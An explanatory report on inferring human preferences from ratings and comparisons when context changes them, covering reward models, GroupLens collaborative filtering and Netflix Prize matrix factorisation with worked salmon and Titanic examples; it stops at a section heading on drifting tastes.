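# Learning human preferences from ratings when preferences depend on context

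## Ratings, comparisons and reward models

Streaming services, recipe sites and chatbots all rely on software that infers what people like from judgements such as a film's star rating, a thumbs up on an answer, or a choice between two replies. This inference is difficult because people seldom like something in every form and at every time of day. In *Intelligent Food Planning*, Freyne and Berkovsky (2010), who were designing a recipe recommender, noted that someone can enjoy smoked salmon but dislike it grilled, or want salmon at dinner but refuse it at breakfast. If this person gives "salmon" four stars out of five on a website, the database records the same 4 whether they were rating last night's smoked salmon or roughly averaging every salmon dish they remember.

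A rating is a score that a person, called a rater, gives to one item on a fixed scale, such as one to five stars or thumbs up or down. The rater can be a site's user or a paid annotator, and the item can be a film, a recipe or a chatbot's response to a prompt. A rating matrix is a table of ratings with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Most of the cells are empty because each rater rates only a fraction of the items. A preference label instead records which of two items a rater chose after seeing them together.

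Context means any circumstance outside the item's name that changes how much a rater likes it. For food, Freyne and Berkovsky mention whether an ingredient is raw or cooked, the cooking method and the quantity in the recipe, and their breakfast example adds timing. A column headed "salmon" has no room for any of these. (Papers on language models often use "context" for the prompt itself, which is a narrower thing.)

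Recommender systems were developed using ratings. Chatbot developers mostly train on comparisons and keep ratings as metadata, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Yet ratings are easy to give, often with a single click, and Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Benefits of Diversity* that they are far more abundant than comparisons. A developer might therefore want to train on ratings instead of preference labels, which this report calls substitution. Whether substitution does any harm depends on what the training procedure uses from each kind of record.

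### From comparisons to scores

A reward model scores an AI system's outputs. Developers train it on human judgements, then use its scores to train the system, because people are too slow to judge every output themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing systems from human feedback, but such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could judge. They showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a reward model to the answers. They then used the model's scores in place of further human judgements. Contractors needed three to five seconds for an average pair, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did.

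For a chatbot, the developer usually takes a language model and adds a small final layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number. The comparisons contain no such numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If items A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

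P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any gap in scores into a probability: a gap of zero gives one half, and a large gap gives nearly one. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' points predicting who wins. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. In practice the developer minimises a loss, a penalty for each label that grows as the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice shrinks:

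loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Say a user asks a chatbot for a dinner idea. Response A proposes smoked salmon, response B grilled salmon, and the reward model currently scores them 2 and 1. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability σ(1), about 0.73. If the rater does choose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chooses B, an outcome to which the model gave only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. Each label pushes the chosen score up and the rejected one down, in proportion to how wrong the prediction was. After a choice of A, and with a step size of one, the scores would move by 0.27 each, to 2.27 and 0.73. The gap is now 1.54 and the predicted probability 0.82. (In a real network the two scores share their parameters, so they cannot move quite this freely.)

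Adding 10 to both original scores makes them 12 and 11, but the gap is still 1, so the probability is still 0.73 and the loss is still 0.31. Comparisons therefore don't determine the overall level of the scores, and Christiano and colleagues shifted theirs to an average of zero. The added constant can also differ between prompts. Both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every answer about salmon and nothing to the score of any answer about tax would not change any predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, therefore advises developers to test a reward model on comparisons that were not used to train it, and not to read its raw score as an absolute amount of value.

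The formula also assumes that each item has a single strength, so the odds must multiply along a chain. If raters prefer A to B by two to one, and B to C by three to one, they must prefer A to C by six to one. Real raters need not follow this pattern. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that when they don't, training with unlimited data still settles on the closest probabilities the formula can express, where closeness gives more weight to pairs that appear often in the data. The developer gets a score for every response whether or not the pattern holds.

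### Two ways to train on ratings

The direct method is to train the model to predict the ratings themselves. If response A has a rating of 5 and response B a rating of 2, the developer trains the model to output 5 for A and 2 for B, usually by minimising the squared difference between output and rating. This preserves ties, because two responses rated 3 have the same target, and it keeps the gap between 5 and 2 larger than the gap between 5 and 4. It also preserves the absolute rating of each response, which matters because the preferred response in a comparison can be the less bad of two wrong answers. The developer can also use data from a rater who has rated only one response.

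The method treats a given score as meaning the same thing from every rater. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine a lenient reviewer who always scores between 0.6 and 1 and a stringent one who never goes above 0.4. Fitting their scores directly would rank everything the lenient reviewer scored above everything the stringent one scored. Common corrections subtract a constant for each rater, and some also rescale the spread of the rater's scores. Both kinds work only if raters differ in that simple way, and both need enough ratings from each person to estimate the correction. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, whose team tried normalising reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful".

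Scores can be harder to learn from than comparisons even without inconsistent raters. Christiano and colleagues trained one reward model on the true score of each clip, with no human in the loop, and another on comparisons. On the robotics tasks, the comparisons worked much better. The team's explanation is that the true scores varied a great deal in size, which made them hard to fit. On the Atari games, where the team had reduced the scores to little more than their sign, neither kind of data was consistently better.

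The other method is pairing, in which the developer takes two ratings by one rater for responses to the same prompt and records only which is higher, so 5 and 2 become "A over B". This removes differences in scale, because a lenient and a stringent rater who agree on the order produce the same label. But 5 against 4, 5 against 2 and 2 against 1 also produce the same label. Equal ratings yield no label, and neither does a lone rating. For a public chatbot, losing the lone ratings could be the most serious loss, since a user who sees one response and clicks a thumb has given no second rating to pair it with. Pairing that thumb with another user's brings back the difference in scales.

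*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) shows the method in current use. Scientists rated five AI-generated hypotheses each, and the researchers turned each scientist's ratings into pairs. They left out tied pairs after finding that this raised accuracy. They also put back some of the strength that pairing removes, by means of a margin, a number that the score gap has to exceed before the loss becomes small. Lambert gives the version from Meta's Llama 2 model, in which a 5 against a 2 gets a margin of 3:

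loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − margin).

For the salmon scores of 2 and 1, adding the margin raises the loss from 0.31 to 2.13, so training keeps widening the gap between them. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. The margin also reintroduces some of the scale differences that pairing had removed, because a rater who uses the whole scale produces larger margins than a cautious rater with the same opinions.

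Christiano and colleagues let contractors mark two clips as equally good and counted the tie as half a win for each, which pulls the gap between their scores towards zero. Many developers discard ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) calls this wasteful, given what the judgements cost to collect, and revives two extensions of Bradley–Terry, from 1967 and 1970, that treat a tie as a third possible outcome with its own probability. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, adopts a similar formula because plain Bradley–Terry often gave tied pairs sizeable score gaps, as if a rater had made a firm choice. Developers can also ask raters directly how strong their preferences are. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes earlier work that used a slider from −1 to 1, or had people sort items into tiers and state how far apart the tiers were. These methods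 give raters more work, which takes away some of the ease that made ratings appealing.

Wang and Shah built a counterexample to the view, held by many researchers, that only the order of ratings can be trusted. Take two items and two raters, assign one item to each rater at random, and assume only that each rater gives better items higher numbers. Nobody has rated both items, so a method that uses only each rater's ordering can do no better than guess at random. Wang and Shah instead favour the item with the higher score, choosing it with a probability that increases with the gap between the scores. Suppose the lenient rater would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and the stringent rater would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the better item goes to the lenient rater, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, so the better item has the higher score by 0.8. If it goes to the stringent rater, the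 scores are 0.3 and 0.7, so the worse item has the higher score, but only by 0.4. Under these assumptions, the higher score is always correct in the assignment with the wider gap. With one of the rules Wang and Shah suggest for setting the probability, the choice in this example is correct about 54% of the time. The numbers therefore carry some information beyond their order, though little in this example, and the proof requires random assignment, which websites cannot provide when users browse freely.

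Fageot and colleagues prefer to combine ratings and comparisons. Their model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose score it learns along with the others, and a favourable rating counts as a win over that item. In simulations, combining ratings and comparisons worked better than using either alone for the same budget, when the order of the best items mattered most and the comparisons were mainly between those items. Because all ratings share the same imaginary item, differences between generous and harsh raters still need a separate correction.

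### When substitution would be harmless

Ratings could replace preference labels without causing problems if four conditions held. Systems from a 1994 news-rating service to the personalised reward models of 2025 and 2026 test these conditions.

1. Raters use the scale alike, or the developer corrects for the differences. Pairing meets this condition for raters who have rated several responses to one prompt. For everyone else the developer has to estimate a correction, with the risks that Langford ran into.

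2. The missing ratings are not a biased selection. People choose what to rate, and the choice may depend on what they think of it. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, collected ratings of randomly chosen songs from users of an online radio service and found them markedly different from ratings of songs the users had picked themselves. Many users also said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Paid annotators who judge whatever pair comes up next do not select in this way, so substitution can import a bias that preference labels never had.

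3. Rating and comparing produce the same order. They may not, even for one person on one day. Wang and Shah concede that workers who spend very little time on each question may give scores that contradict their own rankings, and they limit their argument to careful settings such as peer review. Scales also run out at the top: once two excellent responses both have a 5, the ratings cannot separate them, while a side-by-side comparison might. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons in the first place because people gave them more consistently than scores. Evidence on matched data came late, because, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, explain, existing datasets held the two kinds of judgement in incompatible formats.

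4. The context of the rating matches the context of use. Preference labels can fail here as well. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, lists as an open question whether labels from paid annotators carry over to the people who end up using the system. A comparison does at least hold the moment fixed, since the rater judges both items at one sitting. Two ratings may lie months apart. If our salmon eater gave grilled salmon a 2 at breakfast in March and smoked salmon a 5 at dinner in June, pairing them yields "smoked over grilled", and the label cannot show how much of that was the smoke and how much was the hour. Pooling raters has a similar effect. If everyone chooses smoked salmon at breakfast and grilled at dinner, equal numbers of labels from each meal give a score gap of zero, and the reward model treats as interchangeable two dishes between which no rater was ever indifferent.

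## GroupLens: predicting from similar raters

Averaging everyone's ratings of an item hides the differences between raters. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described a system that uses those differences. It served readers of Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion boards that by then had more than 8,000 sections, called newsgroups, and received about 100 megabytes of new text a day. Readers complained that little of it was worth their time, but they disagreed about which part was. GroupLens users could rate each article from 1 to 5, and the software used everyone's ratings to predict how much each person would like the articles they had not yet opened.

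Collaborative filtering predicts a rater's missing ratings from the ratings of many raters. GroupLens introduced its oldest automated form, the neighbour-based method, which predicts from the most similar raters or, in a later version, the most similar items. The GroupLens software relied on the assumption that people who agreed about past articles will probably agree about new ones, and it did not use the articles' text. Resnick and colleagues conceded that this assumption "will mislead on occasion", but they expected most preferences to be fairly stable over time.

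Resnick and colleagues also knew of evidence against it. An earlier study of five people had found very small correlations between their preferences for newswire articles. They replied that five people may be too few for anyone to find a good match, and that two people can agree about technical articles but not about jokes. Because agreement can depend on the subject, GroupLens kept a separate rating matrix for each newsgroup.

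### The calculation

The software starts by measuring how far two raters agree. Write d_ui for rater u's deviation on item i, which is u's rating of the item minus u's mean rating. The Pearson correlation between raters u and v is

s(u, v) = Σ d_ui d_vi / √(Σ d_ui² × Σ d_vi²),

where each sum runs over the items that both have rated. If u and v tend to go above their own means on the same items, the products in the numerator are mostly positive and the correlation is close to 1. If one goes up where the other goes down, it is close to −1. For this step GroupLens also took the means over the shared items only.

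The next step is to choose neighbours. GroupLens used everyone who had rated the article. *Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Ekstrand, Riedl and Konstan, 2011) says that later systems often keep only the most similar raters, because weakly correlated ones add more noise than information. The survey reports that 20 neighbours worked well on film ratings and suggests starting with 20 to 50 in many other domains.

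The prediction is then the rater's own mean plus a weighted average of the neighbours' deviations on the item:

prediction for u on i = mean of u + Σ s(u, v) d_vi / Σ |s(u, v)|.

Suppose three people have rated some dishes, and the software has to predict what Anna will think of salmon.

| | Curry | Porridge | Omelette | Salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 1 | 3 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
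| Cara | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Over the three shared dishes, everyone's mean is 3. Anna's deviations are +2, −2 and 0, Ben's are +1, −1 and 0, and Cara's are −2, +2 and 0. For Anna and Ben, the products add up to 4 and the denominator is √(8 × 2), also 4, so their correlation is 1. For Anna and Cara, the same sum gives −8/8, or −1. Ben's rating of salmon is 2 above his mean and Cara's is 1 below hers, so Anna's predicted rating is

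3 + [1 × 2 + (−1) × (−1)] / 2 = 4.5.

Cara's dislike of salmon raises the prediction, because she has so far disliked what Anna likes. Negative weights can also correct for a rater who has misread the scale. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a reader who thinks 1 is the top mark. Her ratings correlate negatively with those of people who share her taste, so the software reverses them.

Anna's predicted rating depends a little on which mean is used. Ekstrand and colleagues use each person's mean over everything they have rated, which would include salmon for Ben and Cara. The prediction then falls to about 4.1, partly because Ben's 5 for salmon raises his own mean and so is less far above it.

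### Why the formula uses deviations

If raw scores were used instead of deviations, the weighted average for Anna would be (5 − 2)/2, or 1.5, which makes no sense for someone whose closest match loved the dish. Raw scores can also give bad predictions when every correlation is positive. Resnick and colleagues imagine two readers who agree perfectly, but one only gives scores from 3 to 5 and the other only from 1 to 3. If the first reader gives an article a 5, copying the raw score would predict a 5 from the second reader, who never scores above 3. Using deviations gives the correct prediction of 3, because the first reader's 5 is one point above their mean of 4, and the second reader's mean is 2.

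Subtracting each rater's mean, known as mean-centring, corrects for lenient and stringent raters, but it can also remove real differences in the quality of what they chose to read. If someone opens only excellent articles, their mean is high because the articles are good, and subtracting it makes their high ratings look average.

The formula also doesn't adjust for differences in spread. Ben's deviations on the shared dishes are half the size of Anna's, so his +2 for salmon might correspond to +4 on her scale. Ekstrand and colleagues give a version that divides each neighbour's deviation by the standard deviation of that neighbour's ratings, then multiplies the result by the standard deviation of the target rater's ratings. Three dishes are too few to estimate anyone's spread, and here this version predicts 3 + (4 + 1)/2 = 5.5 for Anna, above the scale's maximum of 5.

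### Smoked or grilled

Suppose that Ben ate his salmon smoked, and Anna will be served hers grilled. The formula's only inputs are who gave each rating, which item they rated, and the number they gave, so it still predicts 4.5. If Ben would have given grilled salmon a 2, his deviation should have been −1, which would have cancelled Cara's contribution and left Anna's prediction at 3.

Splitting the column into "smoked salmon" and "grilled salmon" would keep Ben's 5 out of the wrong prediction, but it would also leave fewer ratings for each prediction. If Cara's 2 was for grilled salmon, the prediction would be 4, based only on the rating of one person with opposite tastes. If her rating was for smoked salmon, like Ben's, there would be no prediction.

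GroupLens largely avoided this problem because its users rated Usenet articles. Each article had a unique identifier and nobody could alter it after posting, so two people who rated the same article had read the same words. Their moods or purposes might have differed, but they were rating the same item, which two people rating "salmon" may not be.

### How well it worked

Four people at the University of Minnesota tried an early version. All four said the predictions matched their interests fairly closely after a start-up period. Miller, Riedl and Konstan reported a seven-week trial in 1997 with 250 users and more than 20,000 articles. Slides by Konstan (2001) give the correlation between predicted and actual ratings for three of the newsgroups, and the correlation when everyone's prediction is simply the average rating.

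| Newsgroup | Personalised prediction | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Linux systems | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Recipes | 0.33 | 0.05 |

The average rating of a recipe was almost useless for predicting what any one reader would think of it. Personalising the predictions helped more for recipes than for the other two newsgroups, but the recipe predictions were still the worst of the three. Neighbour methods also did poorly on recipes in later work. Differences in how people cooked the recipes may have contributed, but GroupLens did not record them. For each rating, it stored the article, the reader's pseudonym, the score, the newsgroup and, optionally, the reading time. Konstan also reports higher accuracy when the software treated newsgroups separately, which supports the idea that people can agree on one subject and not on another.

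These figures cover only articles that people chose to read, a problem Resnick and colleagues had anticipated. If readers pick articles using one prediction method's scores, their ratings cannot fairly test a second method, which might have led them to other articles they would have liked. For their next test, Resnick and colleagues planned to have every participant read and rate a whole set of articles. Marlin and colleagues later collected ratings of randomly chosen songs for much the same reason.

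### Comparing items instead of raters

To find Anna's neighbours, the software has to compare her with every other rater. Any new rating, by her or by anyone else, can change who those neighbours are, so most systems of this kind search for them at the moment they need a prediction. With millions of raters, that is too slow. In 2001 Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues, in *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms*, compared the columns of the matrix instead of the rows. Two items count as similar if the people who rate one above their own mean tend to do the same for the other. The measure that worked best in their tests uses the same deviations as before:

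s(i, j) = Σ d_ui d_uj / √(Σ d_ui² × Σ d_uj²),

except that the sums now run over the raters who have rated both items. The predicted rating is an average of the rater's own ratings of similar items, weighted by similarity:

prediction for u on i = Σ s(i, j) r_uj / Σ |s(i, j)|,

where r_uj is u's rating of item j.

Ben and Cara have both rated salmon, and each has a mean of 3 on the other dishes. Relative to that mean, Ben rated curry +1 and salmon +2, and Cara rated them −2 and −1, which gives curry and salmon a similarity of 4/5, or 0.8. The similarity between porridge and salmon is −0.8. The omelette has no effect because Ben and Cara both rated it at their mean. Anna gave curry 5 and porridge 1, so the formula predicts that she will give salmon (0.8 × 5 − 0.8 × 1)/1.6, or 2. That is plainly wrong, because she loves curry, which is similar to salmon, and hates porridge, which is its opposite.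 The negative similarity causes the error, and Ekstrand and colleagues give two remedies. The developer can ignore negatively related items, or average deviations from a baseline such as Anna's mean instead of raw ratings. Either one changes the prediction to 5.

Comparing items is faster because a shop can do most of the computation in advance. A large shop has many more customers than products, so each product collects many ratings, and one more rarely changes its similarity to other products by much. The shop can therefore compute similarities when traffic is low, store a short list of the nearest items for each product, and look these up when a customer arrives. Sarwar and colleagues tested this on 100,000 ratings from MovieLens, their film recommendation site. Predictions from the full set of similarities missed the actual rating by 0.726 points on average. Storing only the 50 nearest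 films for each film increased the error slightly, to 0.738, and storing 100 increased the speed from 550 predictions a second to 21,505. Comparing items improved accuracy much less than speed. With 60 neighbours, the average error was 0.726, against 0.732 for comparing raters.

Amazon used a method of this type for its product recommendations. Linden, Smith and York described it in 2003 and said that the computing needed while a customer waits did not grow with the number of customers or products.

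Comparing items does not solve the smoked salmon problem. If some raters ate smoked salmon and others ate grilled, the similarity between "salmon" and any other dish mixes the two, and may not be accurate for either.

### Empty cells

Both versions need overlap between the items people have rated, and there is little of it in large catalogues. Sarwar and colleagues included only people who had rated at least 20 films, but 94% of their ratings matrix was still empty. They note that even an active customer of a large bookshop may have bought well under 1% of its stock, since 1% of two million books is 20,000. If two customers each bought 200 of those two million books at random, they would have 0.02 books in common on average. Real overlap is larger because many people buy bestsellers, but many pairs of customers will still have no books in common, so no correlation can be computed for them.

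A small overlap can be worse than none because it can produce a strong but meaningless correlation. If two people share only two rated items and the software computes their means over those two, their correlation is always 1 or −1, unless one of them gave both items the same rating. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a correction for people who share fewer than 50 items, which multiplies their correlation by n/50, where n is the number of shared items. Ben's perfect correlation with Anna is based on three dishes, so it would count as 0.06. Anna's prediction would stay at 4.5, since Cara's weight shrinks by the same factor. But a newcomer who shared 50 dishes with Anna and had a correlation of only 0.5 with her would have about eight times Ben's weight.

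A new rater has no overlap with anyone, so the system can offer her only averages until she has rated some items. Latent-factor models, which became prominent in the Netflix Prize film-prediction contest that began in 2006, can relate people who have no items in common, but they too need some ratings from each person. New items have a similar problem. GroupLens could not make a prediction for an article until somebody had read and rated it, and Resnick and colleagues saw that this gave every reader a reason to wait for somebody else to go first. In the Minnesota pilot, the film newsgroup was so busy that none of the four participants would read even a quarter of it, and they soon dropped it from the test. Resnick and colleagues also worried that a few bad early ratings could bury an article, because the people who would have liked it would never open it and add ratings that might correct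 the early ones.

The new-item problem affects almost every chatbot response, because a chatbot writes a new one for almost every prompt. Most columns of its rating matrix would therefore hold one rating or none, and neither version of the method would have anything to correlate. To use such ratings, a developer needs a model that takes the response itself as input, as a reward model does. Resnick and colleagues had suggested combining readers' ratings with the contents of articles.

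### Different tastes or different meals

Cara's ratings of the three shared dishes are the reverse of Anna's. They might have opposite tastes. They might also have identical tastes, with both liking curry at dinner and porridge at breakfast, if Anna did all her rating at dinner and Cara did all hers at breakfast. Both explanations produce the same matrix, so we can't determine which is true with any formula that uses only the matrix.

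The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the women have opposite tastes, Cara's 2 for salmon suggests that Anna will like it. If they have the same tastes, the 2 applies to salmon at breakfast, and Anna would probably rate it similarly at that meal. If the formula used only Cara's ratings and set her correlation with Anna to 1, it would predict that Anna would give salmon a 2 at breakfast. It now predicts a 4.5 for any meal.

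Collecting more ratings may not help. If Cara always rates at breakfast and Anna at dinner, their correlation stays at −1 however many dishes they both rate, and after 50 shared dishes the correction for small overlaps no longer reduces Cara's weight. If each rates at a random meal, matches and mismatches cancel out and the correlation drifts towards zero, so the software gives Cara almost no weight even though her tastes are exactly Anna's. Ratings can also agree when tastes differ. Ben may like at breakfast what Anna likes only at dinner, in which case they would disagree if they rated the same dishes at the same meal.

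One remedy is to keep a separate matrix for each meal, as GroupLens did for each newsgroup. Someone would have to record the meal with each rating, and every split would leave fewer shared items for computing a correlation. Anna's and Cara's ratings would be in different matrices, so the software would no longer treat them as opposites, but it would have no shared ratings to show that they were alike.

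## The Netflix Prize: learning hidden factors from ratings

Latent-factor models do not require two raters to have rated any of the same items. They use the ratings to learn a vector, or short list of numbers, for each rater and each item, and predict a rating from the rater's vector and the item's vector. They became the leading form of collaborative filtering during the Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009.

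### The contest

Netflix, then a DVD rental company, predicted its customers' ratings with a system called Cinematch. It offered $1 million to the first team to improve on Cinematch's accuracy by 10%, and released the data on 2 October 2006 (*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, 2012). The data held 100,480,507 ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers. Each rating was from 1 to 5 stars and had a date. Competitors received the films' titles and release years, but only an ID number for each customer. The average customer had rated 208 films, one had rated more than 17,000, and about 99% of customer-film pairs had no rating. Earlier public datasets were orders of magnitude smaller (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, 2009).

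Netflix held back another 2.8 million ratings and scored each entry by its root mean squared error, or RMSE, on them. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Squaring makes large errors count for more. Three predictions that each miss by one star have an RMSE of 1, while two perfect predictions and one that misses by three stars have an RMSE of 1.73, although the average miss is one star in both cases. Half of the withheld ratings determined the public leaderboard scores. The judges kept the other half secret and used it to pick the winner.

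On the half of the test data used for judging, Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9525. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, reached 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%, and received the prize in September 2009. A rival team matched its score but submitted 20 minutes later. Netflix planned a second contest that would have included customers' ages, genders and ZIP codes, but dropped it in 2010 after a lawsuit and privacy concerns at the Federal Trade Commission.

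### The parts of a predicted rating

Part of any rating doesn't depend on how well the film suits the person. Koren and Bell, who were both on the winning team, give an example in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*. Suppose the average of all ratings is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than the average film, and Joe, a critical viewer, tends to give 0.3 stars less than the average viewer. The starting prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is then 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. The 0.5 and the −0.3 are bias terms, where "bias" means only a constant offset.

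GroupLens made a similar correction by subtracting each rater's mean, but this made someone who read only excellent articles look generous. Bias terms avoid this mistake because the model estimates the raters' and items' offsets together. If a viewer watches only films with an offset of +0.5 and rates them 4.2 on average, which is 0.5 above the overall mean, the films' offsets account for the whole difference and the viewer's own offset is zero.

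A film with few ratings could still get a misleading offset. Koren and Bell guard against this by dividing the sum of the film's deviations from the overall mean by the number of ratings plus 25. If three people rate a film one star above the mean, its offset is 3/28, or 0.11. With 5,600 such ratings, the average number per film in the Netflix data, the offset is 0.996.

Personal taste enters through the vectors. The full prediction for rater u and item i is

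prediction = μ + b_u + b_i + q_i · p_u,

where μ is the overall mean, b_u and b_i are the bias terms, q_i is the item's vector and p_u is the rater's. The dot means multiplying the vectors' matching entries and adding up the results. Each entry in the film's vector measures how much the film has of some hidden factor, and the matching entry in Joe's vector measures how much he likes that factor. Give *Titanic* the vector (0.5, 0.6) and Joe the vector (0.8, −0.5). The product is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.1, so the prediction rises from 3.9 to 4.0.

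Nobody specifies in advance what the factors should be. When Koren and colleagues plotted the first two factors from the Netflix data, one ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious dramas and comedies with strong female leads. The other ran from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* landed side by side, and only a third factor separated them. Reversing the sign of a factor for every rater and every film would leave all the predictions unchanged, so interpreting a high value on a factor requires looking at which films have it.

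### Training the model

The competitor Simon Funk made this approach popular. Less than a month into the contest, he suddenly appeared in fourth place with a 3.88% improvement over Cinematch, according to a press account quoted in Crooked Timber's *Netflix Weirdness* (2008). Course notes from the University of Edinburgh describe his program as short and simple. In *Interview with Simon Funk* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2007), Funk said the method is easiest to understand in reverse. Multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers gives a full matrix, so one can look for the column and row whose product is closest to the real ratings. Each such pair is one factor.

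The press account added that Netflix had never thought to try the technique, singular value decomposition (SVD), which the Crooked Timber blogger found hard to believe of such a standard tool. But the textbook version needs a complete matrix. Earlier researchers filled the empty cells with guesses, which made the data enormous and could distort it. Funk's method skips the empty cells and fits only the known ratings. It looks for the biases and vectors that minimise

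Σ [(actual − predicted)² + λ(b_u² + b_i² + |q_i|² + |p_u|²)],

where the sum runs over the known ratings and |q_i|² is the sum of the squared entries of q_i. The second part is regularisation, a penalty on large numbers. Without it, a model with 100 factors could fit a person's 20 ratings perfectly and predict the 21st badly. With it, a bias or a vector entry grows only if the ratings give enough reason.

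The program goes through the ratings one at a time. For each, it computes the error e, the actual rating minus the predicted one, and then adjusts the parameters:

b_u ← b_u + γ(e − λb_u)

b_i ← b_i + γ(e − λb_i)

q_i ← q_i + γ(e p_u − λq_i)

p_u ← p_u + γ(e q_i − λp_u)

The arrow means "replace with", and γ sets the size of the step. Koren and Bell used γ = 0.005 and λ = 0.02 on the Netflix data. If Joe gives *Titanic* 5 stars where the model predicted 4, then e = 1, and one update changes the numbers as follows.

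| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Joe's bias | −0.3 | −0.29497 |
| *Titanic*'s bias | 0.5 | 0.50495 |
| *Titanic*'s vector | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.50395, 0.59744) |
| Joe's vector | (0.8, −0.5) | (0.80242, −0.49695) |
| Prediction | 4.000 | 4.017 |

The first entry of *Titanic*'s vector rises by 0.00395. The error times Joe's entry is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, the penalty is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and the difference of 0.79 is multiplied by 0.005. The entry rises because Joe likes the first factor and liked the film more than expected, which suggests that the film has more of that factor. Joe dislikes the second factor, so *Titanic*'s second entry falls. His dislike of that factor also weakens slightly, because he enjoyed a film that has it.

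Each step is tiny, but the program passes over the whole dataset many times, and every rating of *Titanic* adjusts the same film vector. These shared vectors let the model connect people who have rated none of the same films. Suppose Anna has rated only film A and Ben only film B, while thousands of other people have rated both. Those people's ratings determine how the two films' vectors relate to each other, so what the model learns about Anna from film A also predicts her reaction to film B. With 100 factors, the vectors for all raters and films contain about 50 million numbers, compared with 8.5 billion cells in the full matrix.

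The program can't learn a vector for a film that nobody has rated, so its best prediction is the rater's own average. Factorised reward models avoid this problem by computing a response's vector from its text.

With 200 factors, the basic model had an RMSE of 0.9009 on the half of the withheld ratings used for the leaderboard, compared with 0.9514 for Cinematch. This one fairly simple model achieved over half of the improvement that the prize required. To achieve the rest, the leading teams blended many models. Koren and colleagues combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from variants of the basic model. Neighbour-based methods remained competitive, and a refined version by Koren reached 0.9002.

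This approach, called matrix factorisation, has remained competitive with neural networks. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2021), Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 26 papers that proposed neural recommenders. They could reproduce only 12, and properly tuned versions of older, simpler methods beat 11 of those. The papers were about choosing a short list of items to recommend rather than predicting star ratings.

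### How much of a rating is taste

We can estimate how much each part of the model contributes from published errors on the Netflix data. Predicting the overall mean every time gives an RMSE of 1.1296, according to lecture slides by Leskovec and Ghashami (2022). Its square, 1.276, is the total variation to explain. Squaring the RMSE of a better predictor gives the variation that predictor leaves unexplained. The film-average error below also comes from Leskovec and Ghashami, and the next three errors come from Koren and Bell.

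| Predictor | RMSE | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 1.1296 | 0% |
| Each film's average | 1.0533 | 13% |
| Rater and film biases | 0.9799 | 25% |
| Biases that change over time | 0.9555 | 28% |
| Biases and personal vectors, changing over time | 0.8799 | 39% |
| Winning blend | 0.8554 | 43% |

By this arithmetic, the bias terms account for about 28% of the variation and personal taste for another 11%, leaving 61% unexplained. The winning blend reduced the unexplained part to 57%. That remainder includes noise, as well as any tastes that the models had too little data to learn and any hidden context. Netflix had also deliberately altered some ratings and dates to protect its customers' privacy.

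The bias terms alone were nearly as accurate as Cinematch, although on any given day they would rank the films in the same order for everyone. They remained just as important in more elaborate models. Koren's work on the final entry, described in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (2009), began with improving the biases, which also improved the models built on them.

A reward model trained on average ratings learns something like the film's average, which explains 13% of the variation here. Knowing that Joe is a harsh critic helps predict his ratings, but it doesn't help choose a film for him, because it lowers all his predictions equally. Only the film's general appeal, at about 13%, and Joe's personal taste, at about 11%, could affect the choice. A reward model that scores every response for an average user would therefore miss nearly half of the predictable variation that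 matters for choosing. The proportions may be quite different for chatbots. Almost everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, so general quality could matter more for factual questions than for films, and less for jokes or dinner ideas.

Films also had thousands of ratings each, so their averages were reliable. A chatbot response usually has one, which reflects the rater's generosity, taste and whatever else affected them, as well as the response's quality. A reward model can average out some of these other influences by learning from many similar responses, if the influences are unrelated to the kind of response. If harsh raters ask most of the legal questions, the model will learn to score legal answers too low.

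### Tastes that drift

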